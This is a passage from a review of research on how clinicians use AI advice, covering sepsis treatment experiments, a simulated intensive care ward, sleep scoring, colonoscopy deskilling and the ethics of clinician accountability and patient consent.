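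Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this expectation on 228 US critical care physicians in late 2025. Their AI system finds 100 past patients similar to the current one and ranks 12 treatment plans by the share of patients given each plan who died in hospital. Each plan combines one of four fluid options with one of three vasopressor options. With only 100 patients divided among the plans, some of these death rates may depend on a handful of people.

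In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's plans had better estimated outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. This advantage disappeared when the plausible treatments differed widely, and those are often the cases where doctors most want help. The experiment therefore used six complex cases. One was an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia, falling blood pressure and worsening lungs. More fluid might help her circulation but harm her breathing.

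The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: the plan with the lowest estimated risk, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. Each physician decided four to six cases, one of them without AI, and chose from 14 to 16 plans. Five sepsis experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's output. A decision counted as optimal if no plan for that patient had a higher rating.

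| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best when the AI recommended a treatment, the most direct advice, and worst with the advice that left them the most to work out, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). They did not do significantly better with a recommended treatment than with options to consider (p = 0.14) or no advice (p = 0.077). The physicians therefore overcame poor recommendations, but the experiment does not show that the AI improved their decisions.

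Sivaraman and colleagues originally planned to analyse the experts' full seven-point ratings rather than the share of optimal decisions. In that analysis, recommending a treatment beat listing options to avoid by a much smaller margin, and the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The ranking of the formats is therefore less certain than the main result suggests.

### How physicians improved on poor advice

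Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in only 26.8% of decisions, up from 8.0% among unaided physicians. The physicians who saw the recommendation made optimal decisions 56.3% of the time, so more than half of their optimal decisions must have been for plans that the AI had not recommended.

Many physicians chose a plan one step away from the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of none. When the recommendation was poor, the share who chose a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this rise alone could be due to chance. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. In one case, the share of physicians who chose to add a vasopressor only if fluid failed rose by 24 points, although the system could not recommend conditional plans. *Ignore,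 Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of 24 intensive care clinicians, had already described doctors as negotiating with an AI system's advice.

The physicians shifted towards the exact recommended plan about as much when it was poor as when it was good, so this pattern does not prove that they recognised bad advice. Moving part of the way also helps only if the best plan is near the recommended one. If the best plan had been to remove fluid and the AI had recommended giving more, a compromise would have left the patient worse off. In the cases with poor advice, the best plan usually was near the recommended one, and the odds of an optimal decision were 48 times as high for neighbouring plans as for more distant ones. However, the reported percentages imply that only about four of the six cases had poor recommendations, so this result may be due to the particular cases used.

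Sivaraman and colleagues infer that simple advice left physicians with more attention for the patient, which may be another reason why the single recommendation did well. In their comments, seven physicians wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Some of those who saw several options found them confusing, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid would have preferred to hear what to do. However, physicians rated the three formats about equally usable.

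Lists of options to avoid may also have done badly because physicians would usually have avoided those options anyway. Unaided physicians chose the listed plans only 10.2% of the time. Physicians can also overrely on warnings, as they can on recommendations. When the list wrongly included a good plan, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Physicians who saw options had more to decide for themselves, but they did no better than physicians without AI. This is evidence that more room for reasoning is not enough to improve decisions. It does not show that reasoning is harmful, since physicians who saw a single recommendation also seem to have reasoned a good deal. The result also does not show whether a better explanation would have helped, because the single recommendation came with only a general note that it was based on 100 similar patients. Across the three groups, 23 participants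 asked for a causal explanation.

### What reasoning cues add

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had pointed towards less direct advice. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) treat an AI display as a set of separate pieces of information, or cues, that can each affect a doctor's thinking. They designed eight kinds of cue for sepsis, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and recommended plans. In one display, a doctor could select a plan and see the estimated risk that the patient would need a second-line drug.

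The researchers interviewed six intensive care teams and listened to 25 physicians think aloud as they treated complex cases. Different cues helped with different parts of the decision, such as resolving contradictory findings, considering alternatives or settling on a plan. Physicians valued cues that addressed something they were deciding at the time and added to what they already knew. This may explain why feature-importance explanations often disappoint experts.

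The study suggested that indirect tools might be more useful than recommendations when the right treatment is hard to predict. The experiment with 228 physicians found no benefit from either of the two less direct formats it tested. But it did not test most of the eight cues, so some, such as an alert to an unusual laboratory result, might still help. Asking doctors to think aloud can reveal how a cue affects their reasoning, but only an experiment that scores their decisions can show whether those decisions improve.

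### Which designs have evidence from clinicians

Physicians have taken part in randomised tests of answering before seeing the advice, the traffic light, example images and the three formats for sepsis advice. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a ranked list of diagnoses. But the evidence for delaying advice comes from lay people, as do the main evidence that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance and the finding that people dislike the most effective designs. Everett and colleagues' physicians showed little sign of that dislike.

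The experiments with clinicians have not adequately tested whether forcing physicians to commit to a diagnosis first protects their correct answers from wrong advice, which is where forcing should matter most. Everett and colleagues recorded physicians' first answers but planted no errors in the advice. Qazi and colleagues planted errors but did not require a first answer. Xu and colleagues did both, but too few of their physicians' first answers were correct to test whether wrong advice would overturn them. An experiment that gave both right and wrong advice to physicians who were usually right on their own could show whether committing to a diagnosis first raises RSR, and how much good advice physicians would reject as a result.

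## Whether experiments predict what clinicians do at work

Most experiments on AI explanations show clinicians invented or past cases on a computer screen, so they may not predict what clinicians do at work. In a more realistic test, intensive care physicians on a simulated ward stopped most of the unsafe doses an AI system recommended, but there is little evidence that the explanations alerted them. Studies using real patients' records are small, and trials in routine care tend to test whole AI systems rather than their explanations.

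### What vignettes leave out

A vignette study usually gives the clinician a tidy summary and one question to answer. Even experiments with real scans leave out a lot. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), radiologists read chest X-rays without the patients' earlier images or clinical information, and could not zoom in. The table gives the likely consequences of six common omissions. Most are predictions that few experiments have tested.

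| Missing from vignettes | Resisting wrong advice at work | Influence of explanations at work |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Easier, because the clinician can examine her again or repeat a test | Smaller if an examination settles the question |
| Colleagues | Easier if they disagree with the AI, harder if they support it | Smaller if a colleague gives a better reason |
| Time pressure | Harder | Smaller if nobody reads them, larger if they replace checking |
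| Liability | Unclear, since following or overriding the AI could each seem easier to defend | Larger if clinicians need a reason to put in the record |
| Repeated use | Harder if a long run of good advice makes clinicians complacent | Smaller as clinicians stop reading them |
| Feedback | Easier if errors come to light | Larger if clinicians learn which reasons accompany errors |

Repeated use may matter most, because experimenters make AI systems fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In the antidepressant experiment, one in three recommendations was wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of their vignettes. A physician may become suspicious after three bad recommendations in an hour but stop checking after 200 good ones in a row. Vignette studies could therefore underestimate automation bias, even without counting any loss of skill from long use.

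A vignette that asks only one question can also miss harm. The ophthalmologists in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) thought an AI system's marks on eye images made them faster, but found the marks deceptive. The system detected only diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), not glaucoma or tumours. An experiment that scored only diagnoses of retinopathy would not record a tumour that a doctor missed because of the marks.

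### A simulated intensive care ward

Researchers at Imperial College London tested 38 physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a colleague who played the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) covers the decisions of all 38. An earlier eye-tracking paper on the same experiment, by Nagendran and colleagues, covers the 19 whose eye movements the equipment could record.

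Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. In one case, the AI recommended a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

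Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones, leaving about six of 76 that they would have let through without asking anyone.

The paper's abstract compares the 92% with the 29%, which is misleading because the 29% leaves out requests for help. Physicians asked for a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so the equivalent figure for safe advice must be between 36% and 65%. They had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so the AI did not prompt all of these requests.

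These physicians seem to have resisted bad advice much better than participants in most vignette studies, but greater realism is only one possible reason. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. The physicians had already chosen their own doses, and they knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. Being asked whether they would stop a treatment may also have made them look for a reason to do so. They also worked without time pressure, and such pressure would normally make errors easier to miss.

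The 29% matters more when unsafe advice is rarer than in the experiment, where it made up a third of the recommendations. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians stopped advice at the same rates, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Stopping a safe dose is not necessarily a mistake, since doctors disagree widely about sepsis. Among the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data, the first fluid dose differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml per hour. Even so, a hospital that installed such a system would get much less use out of it than one would expect from its accuracy.

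Physicians could also reject an unsafe dose and still move their own prescription towards it. Their weight of advice, meaning how far they moved from their initial dose towards the recommended one as a share of the gap, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Because the unsafe doses were further from their own, the same weight could produce a larger change. Physicians changed their vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues report that the physicians who changed their doses most tended to ask for help, which would limit the harm on a ward where a senior doctor was available.

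### Where the physicians looked

Physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the increase was on the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians also did not look significantly more at the patient, the monitor or the chart after unsafe advice.

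The simplest interpretation is that physicians recognised an extreme dose and did not need to investigate why the AI had recommended it. This fits the redundancy view. However, 94 is a quarter more than 75, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated that their sample was too small to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. The sample was also less experienced than the full group, since only six of the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data were senior, compared with 15 of the 19 without it.

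The time a physician spends looking at an explanation also doesn't show whether they used it. They might take in a short list of variables at a glance, or stare at it because it makes no sense. The more serious limitation is that no group saw the doses without the explanations, so the explanations' effect on the physicians' decisions is unknown.

The simulation did test one influence that vignettes leave out, persuasion by a colleague. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI. The nurse persuaded two of the 38 physicians, both junior, to accept an unsafe recommendation they had intended to stop. Real colleagues may be more persuasive than a nurse limited to scripted answers, and they may also argue against the AI.

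### Professional sleep scorers

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) also came closer to ordinary work, by testing a routine part of diagnosing sleep disorders. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, on recordings from a German hospital. An AI system suggested where arousals began, either from the start of scoring or as a check after the scorer had finished. In half of the conditions, it also showed its confidence, its threshold for suggesting an arousal, and which signals had influenced it.

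The paper reports that scorers did 18% better with explanations than without them, and 30% better when the AI served as a final check. Kraft and colleagues calculated these figures after dividing each result by the AI's own result on the same recording, so they are not direct comparisons of the scorers' results. The table shows why this matters. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of marked arousals that were real with the share of real arousals that were marked.

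| AI assistance | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final check, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Final check, without explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, without explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On average, scorers did almost equally well with explanations (about 0.57) and without them (0.55). The ratios favour explanations mainly because the AI did worse on the recordings shown with explanations. In each condition, all eight scorers saw the same recording, from a different patient each time, so nobody can separate the effect of the explanations from the difficulty of the recording.

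The standard for a "real" arousal also favoured the AI, because it came from the same expert annotations that the researchers had used to train the AI. Kraft and colleagues also compared the final checks with a consensus of the scorers' own unaided work and the original annotations. By that standard, the average score was 0.57 with or without the AI's help. With help, scorers found more real arousals but also added more false ones, and the researchers conclude that on average the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. Scorers added more of the suggested arousals when they saw explanations, as the persuasion view predicts, but the difference between recordings could also explain this.

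Watching people do a long, repetitive task revealed a kind of reliance that a short vignette would probably miss. In the condition with unexplained suggestions from the start, one scorer looked only at the parts of the recording that the AI had marked. This worked well because the AI was accurate on that recording, but the scorer would have missed any arousal that the AI missed.

Many experts declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that the study would make their expert knowledge public. The scorers who volunteered therefore probably think better of AI than their colleagues do.

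### Patient records in nephrology and obstetrics

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AICare that three hospital departments in China already use. It predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year or whether a pregnant woman will give birth early. It shows how the risk has changed over time, which factors influenced it, and how the patient compares with others, and it provides a summary written by a language model.

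The 16 participants, who included physicians, nurses and students, judged past cases in a quiet office, although the paper calls this a real-world study. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary digital record. Here too, nobody saw the predictions without the explanations.

Participants' confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 with AICare, and they reported a lower mental workload. Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy for only eight participants. It rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). As in the first melanoma experiment, the evidence that clinicians became more confident is stronger than the evidence that they became more accurate.

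Zhu and colleagues argue that senior clinicians used AICare to challenge the AI's reasoning, while junior clinicians used it to organise their own. In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more often and switched more between past and current data. This fits the claim that they were checking the AI, but the recordings included only three junior clinicians, and moving a cursor over a graph does not show that someone found an error. A better test would be whether the more active users rejected AICare's wrong predictions more often.

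### How much time explanations take

In the sleep study, median scoring times were 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without them in one pair of conditions, and 36 and 18 minutes in the other. Part of the extra time came from the experiment itself, because the researchers required scorers to engage with the explanations. Scorers also sped up once they were familiar with the explanations.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians who were thinking aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on the quickest kind of explanation and over 30 on the slowest. At 17 seconds each, explanations for 100 patients would take about 28 minutes. But talking slows people down, and explanations added hardly any time in the earlier sepsis vignettes, where doctors did not have to comment.

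Ophthalmologists read many similar images, so small delays add up. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' speed and accuracy, and how well explanations fit into diagnosis and treatment. Other experiments in ophthalmology show that explanations can save time. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, for example, six ophthalmologists screening images for diabetic retinopathy decided faster with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone or without AI, though explanations added little to their accuracy overall.

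*The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* reports a similar result for an eye infection. Novices took longer per image with AI than without it, and maps that explained the AI's output reduced the delay. These results may not carry over to treatment decisions, because an explanation of a dose or a long-term risk cannot save time by showing the doctor where to look.

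### Why wanting explanations is weak evidence

Clinicians often say that they want explanations from AI systems. In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% of 33 physicians and medical students agreed that such explanations were important. This preference did not protect them from error, since about half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. The study did not record what participants would have decided without AI, so it cannot show that the explanations misled them.

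The clinicians' answers also depended on the question. When they rated specific displays of chest X-rays, they found those with a heat map harder to understand than those with no explanation, and less helpful for working quickly. Clinicians who agree that explanations are important may be imagining a good one that takes no extra time.

A clinician may also want an explanation for reasons unrelated to her decision, such as answering a patient's questions, writing a justification in the record or teaching a student. These are good reasons to provide explanations, but they do not mean that the explanations will change her diagnosis or help her notice a mistake.

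Clinicians' reports about their own decisions can be wrong even when they are sincere. In both sepsis studies by Nagendran and colleagues, ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match what doctors did. In *Artificial intelligence support improves diagnosis accuracy in anterior segment eye diseases*, ophthalmologists also worried that an AI system would slow them down, but their measured response times tended to be shorter with it.

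Research on AI in healthcare nevertheless depends heavily on self-reports. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 mainly asked people to rate their own trust.

### What a field trial would need to measure

Some studies in Strong and colleagues' review measured results in routine care. A randomised trial of decision support for asthma recorded patients' attacks, and another trial compared AI-guided screening for heart muscle disease with routine obstetric care. Such trials can show whether an AI system helps patients, but not how much its explanations contribute. The emergency physicians in Ud Din and colleagues' imaging review saw heat maps on real shifts and kept to their own diagnoses, which suggests that clinicians may follow AI less at work than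 in vignettes. Evidence from routine care that isolates the effect of explanations is very hard to find.

A field trial could test how explanations affect decisions at work by giving all clinicians the same AI recommendations and randomly choosing who also sees the explanations. Randomising clinicians or wards would be better than randomising patients. A doctor who learned from the explanations that a model gives too much weight to old age would remember this when treating patients whose explanations were hidden, which would make the two conditions look more alike.

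Researchers should mainly report how often clinicians' final decisions were right, separating cases where the AI's recommendation was right from cases where it was wrong. They would need to establish the right answer from later tests or from experts who did not know what the AI had recommended. To calculate RAIR and RSR, they would also need each clinician's answer before seeing the recommendation. Asking for it every time would slow the work and might change how clinicians use the AI, so researchers could ask in a random sample of cases.

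The trial would have to be large. If the AI is right in 90% of cases and clinicians in 80%, with independent errors, the clinician is right and the AI wrong in only 8% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 70% to 60%, the trial would need about 350 such cases in each group, or roughly 4,400 patients per group. It would need more patients if some clinicians were consistently easier to mislead than others. A busy radiology department could enroll that many, but the small studies described here could not.

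The trial should last for months, so that researchers could see whether clinicians stopped reading the explanations or learned from them. The software could record when clinicians opened an explanation, how long they took to decide, and whether they then ordered another test or sought a second opinion. The trial should also measure patients' outcomes, because explanations that prevented a few missed cancers might also lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

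Researchers could not ethically give clinicians deliberately dangerous advice about real patients, so a field trial could study only the mistakes the AI made on its own. The rarest and most harmful ones might never occur during the trial. Researchers would still need simulations to test those, preferably with less obvious errors than the extreme doses in the Imperial experiment and with a group of physicians who saw no explanations.

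## Ethical reasons for leaving the decision with a clinician

People who want a clinician to make the final decision often expect her to catch the AI system's mistakes. This argument fails if patients do worse when she makes the final decision, and it is weak where the AI is clearly more accurate than she is. Other arguments could still hold in those cases: someone should be accountable for the decision, the best treatment depends on what the patient values, consent requires reasons that a patient can question, and some patients object to machines deciding about them. Few of these other arguments require an explanation of how the AI reached a particular recommendation.

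### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

If an AI system is more accurate than the people who use it, they can improve their accuracy by always following it. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) that the only reasons to involve a person are then ethical and legal.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The second comparison is a strict standard, because a hospital may not know beforehand whether its doctors or its software will do better.

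The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

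Experiments with clinicians show a similar pattern. The table's figure for CORA alone comes from the published counts of right and wrong decisions.

| Experiment | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI's recommendation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First melanoma experiment (Chanda and colleagues) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 81% |
| Dermatology questions with CORA (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
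| Skin photographs, physicians' first diagnosis (Xu and colleagues) | 11.5% | about 33% | about 79% |
| Chest X-rays (Solomon and colleagues) | 38% | 52% | 67% |
| Sepsis treatment plans (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

Clinicians beat the AI only in the sepsis experiment, where the AI's advice was often poor. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone also scored slightly higher than the physicians who worked with it.

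Physicians using CORA added about twice as many errors as they corrected. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and physicians ended up right in 31 of those, about a third. But they ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right.

Let *a* and *c* again be the shares of cases that the AI and the clinician each get right alone. If their errors are independent and she never changes an answer that matches the AI's, she improves on the AI alone only if

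RSR × *c*(1 − *a*) > (1 − RAIR) × *a*(1 − *c*)

A clinician who makes the final decision is at least as accurate as the AI only if she corrects it at least as often as she rejects a right recommendation and stays wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, she has to accept at least 79% of its corrections to match it, even if she never gives up a right answer. The physicians in CORA accepted 64%.

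However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally. A clinician who adds several harmless errors but stops one fatal overdose may be worth having. Physicians in the Imperial College simulation stopped most of the unsafe doses, which were extreme. The outcome argument for leaving the decision with a clinician is therefore more convincing for rare errors that are dangerous and obvious than for everyday accuracy.

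Clinicians might also get better at checking AI output with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they worked. When people saw explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although this estimate is based on 24 results and its credible interval includes zero.

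No study in the reanalysis varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. If feedback does matter, many clinicians are in a poor position to learn. For example, a radiologist may never find out whether a nodule she dismissed was cancer.

### Facts that the system lacks

Most of these experiments gave the clinician little or no information that the AI lacked, so they can't test the argument that she knows things about the patient that the software has no data on. On a ward, she may know that he had a seizure twenty minutes ago, has stopped taking his tablets or looks much worse than she would expect from his numbers.

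To use what she knows, she has to find out whether the AI has already taken it into account. A list of the data the system received would often be enough. If the seizure is missing, she can discount the sepsis warning or enter the seizure and run the model again. Feature importance would also show how much the lactate affected the warning, but she doesn't need it to see that the seizure is missing.

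This argument will weaken as AI systems read more of the record and question patients themselves. It also supports dividing the work as much as it supports giving the clinician the final decision. The clinician could examine the patient and supply the findings while the software estimates the risk. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In these experiments, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but chance could explain the gain.

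### Whether long use erodes skill

Clinicians may become worse at checking an AI system after years of using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The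 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The patients differed slightly between the two periods, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

The study can't show that AI caused the fall in detection. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal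 variation as a possible cause and calls the result an early signal.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably, as what they call skill reallocation. A doctor who expects the software to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. This shift is a problem only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study hypothesis-generating.

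A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients, was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss or gain remains possible. Less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9% of examinations before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Their rate after removal was not significantly different from their rate before the AI.

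The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could fade once doctors stop using the AI. This would be less reassuring in a hospital that never turns the AI off. The outcome argument depends most on doctors' skill at noticing polyps that the AI misses while it is running, and neither study measured that skill.

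### Answering for advice that nobody can check

Even if an AI system made better decisions without a clinician, a patient harmed by one of those decisions would want someone to explain what happened, apologise and put it right. Software can give a reason for a decision, but it can't lose its licence or feel obliged to do better. This is a reason to make a person accountable, though it doesn't by itself show that this person must make every decision.

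It also seems unfair to hold a clinician responsible for advice she cannot check. *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) examines what happens when a clinician and an opaque system disagree. She could exchange reasons with another doctor to find out who overlooked something, but she can't do this with the system, so she doesn't know how much weight its answer deserves. She may then follow it defensively, because overruling it would be harder to justify if she turned out to be wrong. This could harm patients even if the system improved diagnosis on average. Grote and Berens do not regard any of these problems as a decisive argument against using such systems.

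*When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) compares an AI's opinion with a colleague's. The colleague has examined the patient, can explain the opinion and bears responsibility for it. With an AI, the clinician remains responsible for a conclusion that depends heavily on something she cannot inspect. She also gets the AI's opinion on every case, whereas she would ask a colleague only when in doubt.

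Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a clinician does not need to see inside a system to have good reason to believe its results. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably gives right answers. The evidence for reliability includes validation tests, checks that small changes in the data do not greatly change the results, a history of successful use and the judgement of experts. This resembles London's defence of opaque systems, but Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable result is not enough to justify acting on it, and that someone still has to deliberate about what to do for the patient.

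Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this persuasive but still worry that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. For example, a system might reliably predict that a woman's cancer will return without giving her doctor grounds to recommend another round of chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, acknowledge that several commentators questioned whether reliability could replace transparency and whether it was enough for trust.

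Reliabilism gives a good answer to the problem of responsibility if responsibility is shared. A doctor who acts on a potassium result hasn't checked the laboratory's analyser and usually couldn't. She is responsible for ordering the test, noticing an implausible result and treating the patient sensibly, while the laboratory is responsible for the analyser. She can be responsible for relying on an AI system in the same way if she has good evidence of its accuracy in patients like hers, knows when it tends to fail and is free to reject its advice. If any of these conditions isn't met, someone else should bear at least part of the responsibility.

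The clinician owes the patient an explanation of her own decision afterwards. She could reasonably say, "I followed the system because it is right in 94% of such scans here, and nothing about yours was unusual," without including a heat map. She would need a faithful explanation of the system's output only if she claimed to know why it had flagged this scan.

In a blog post about their paper *Responsibility, Second Opinions, and Peer-Disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel propose a rule that also works without explanations. The AI serves as a second opinion, and if it disagrees with the physician, she can consult another physician. They acknowledge that she might look at the AI's diagnosis first and shape her own to match it.

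The rule would also be expensive. If an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses, a physician is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, they would disagree in 26 cases out of 100. They would also agree on a wrong answer in two cases, which nobody would look at again.

### The patient's values and consent

A treatment that is best for one patient may be wrong for another with the same disease. Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis system ranks plans by the share of similar patients who died in hospital. A frail woman of 87 might accept a slightly higher risk of death to avoid a ventilator, but the ranking does not account for that preference. Abgrall and colleagues warn of a new paternalism in which people assume that the computer's recommendation is best.

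To respect a patient's values, the software has to show the likely benefits and harms of each option and what its ranking is meant to achieve. A list of the variables that influenced the ranking would not help the patient choose. The argument also supports the patient's authority more than the clinician's, because clinicians can misjudge what a patient wants. The clinician's job here is to ask and listen. The argument applies less to diagnosis, since a patient's values do not affect whether they have pneumonia, although they may affect how many tests the patient will accept.

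Consent requires more, because a patient should be able to question the reasons for a treatment before agreeing to it. If a surgeon recommends an operation because of an AI's risk score, the patient may ask why his score is high. She could tell him that about 30 of every 100 patients with this score die within a year and that nobody knows exactly why the system gave him that score. Patients often consent to drugs on a similar basis. But if he suspects that the system wrongly counted him as a smoker, he needs to know what data it used.

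If the surgeon gives a reason for the score, it should be faithful. A plausible but false reason would mislead the patient about what he was agreeing to, even if the operation was the right choice. Experiments that measure only decisions would not detect this wrong.

It is less clear whether clinicians must tell patients that they used AI. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, notes that most people accept such a duty but finds the four main arguments for it unconvincing. He also worries that disclosure could help others avoid accountability for misusing a system. This is a danger if a hospital treats a sentence on a consent form as permission for any use of the system, but a patient who never learns that a score influenced his treatment can't question it.

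### How physicians' use of AI affects patients' trust

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* tested whether people mind their doctors using AI. In two online experiments, 489 and then 570 members of the German public imagined being patients at four eye consultations. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in the eye images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment varied whether the physician looked at the AI's output alongside the images or only after forming her own view. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

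| Physician's use of AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen alongside the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features, seen after her own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen alongside the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after her own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

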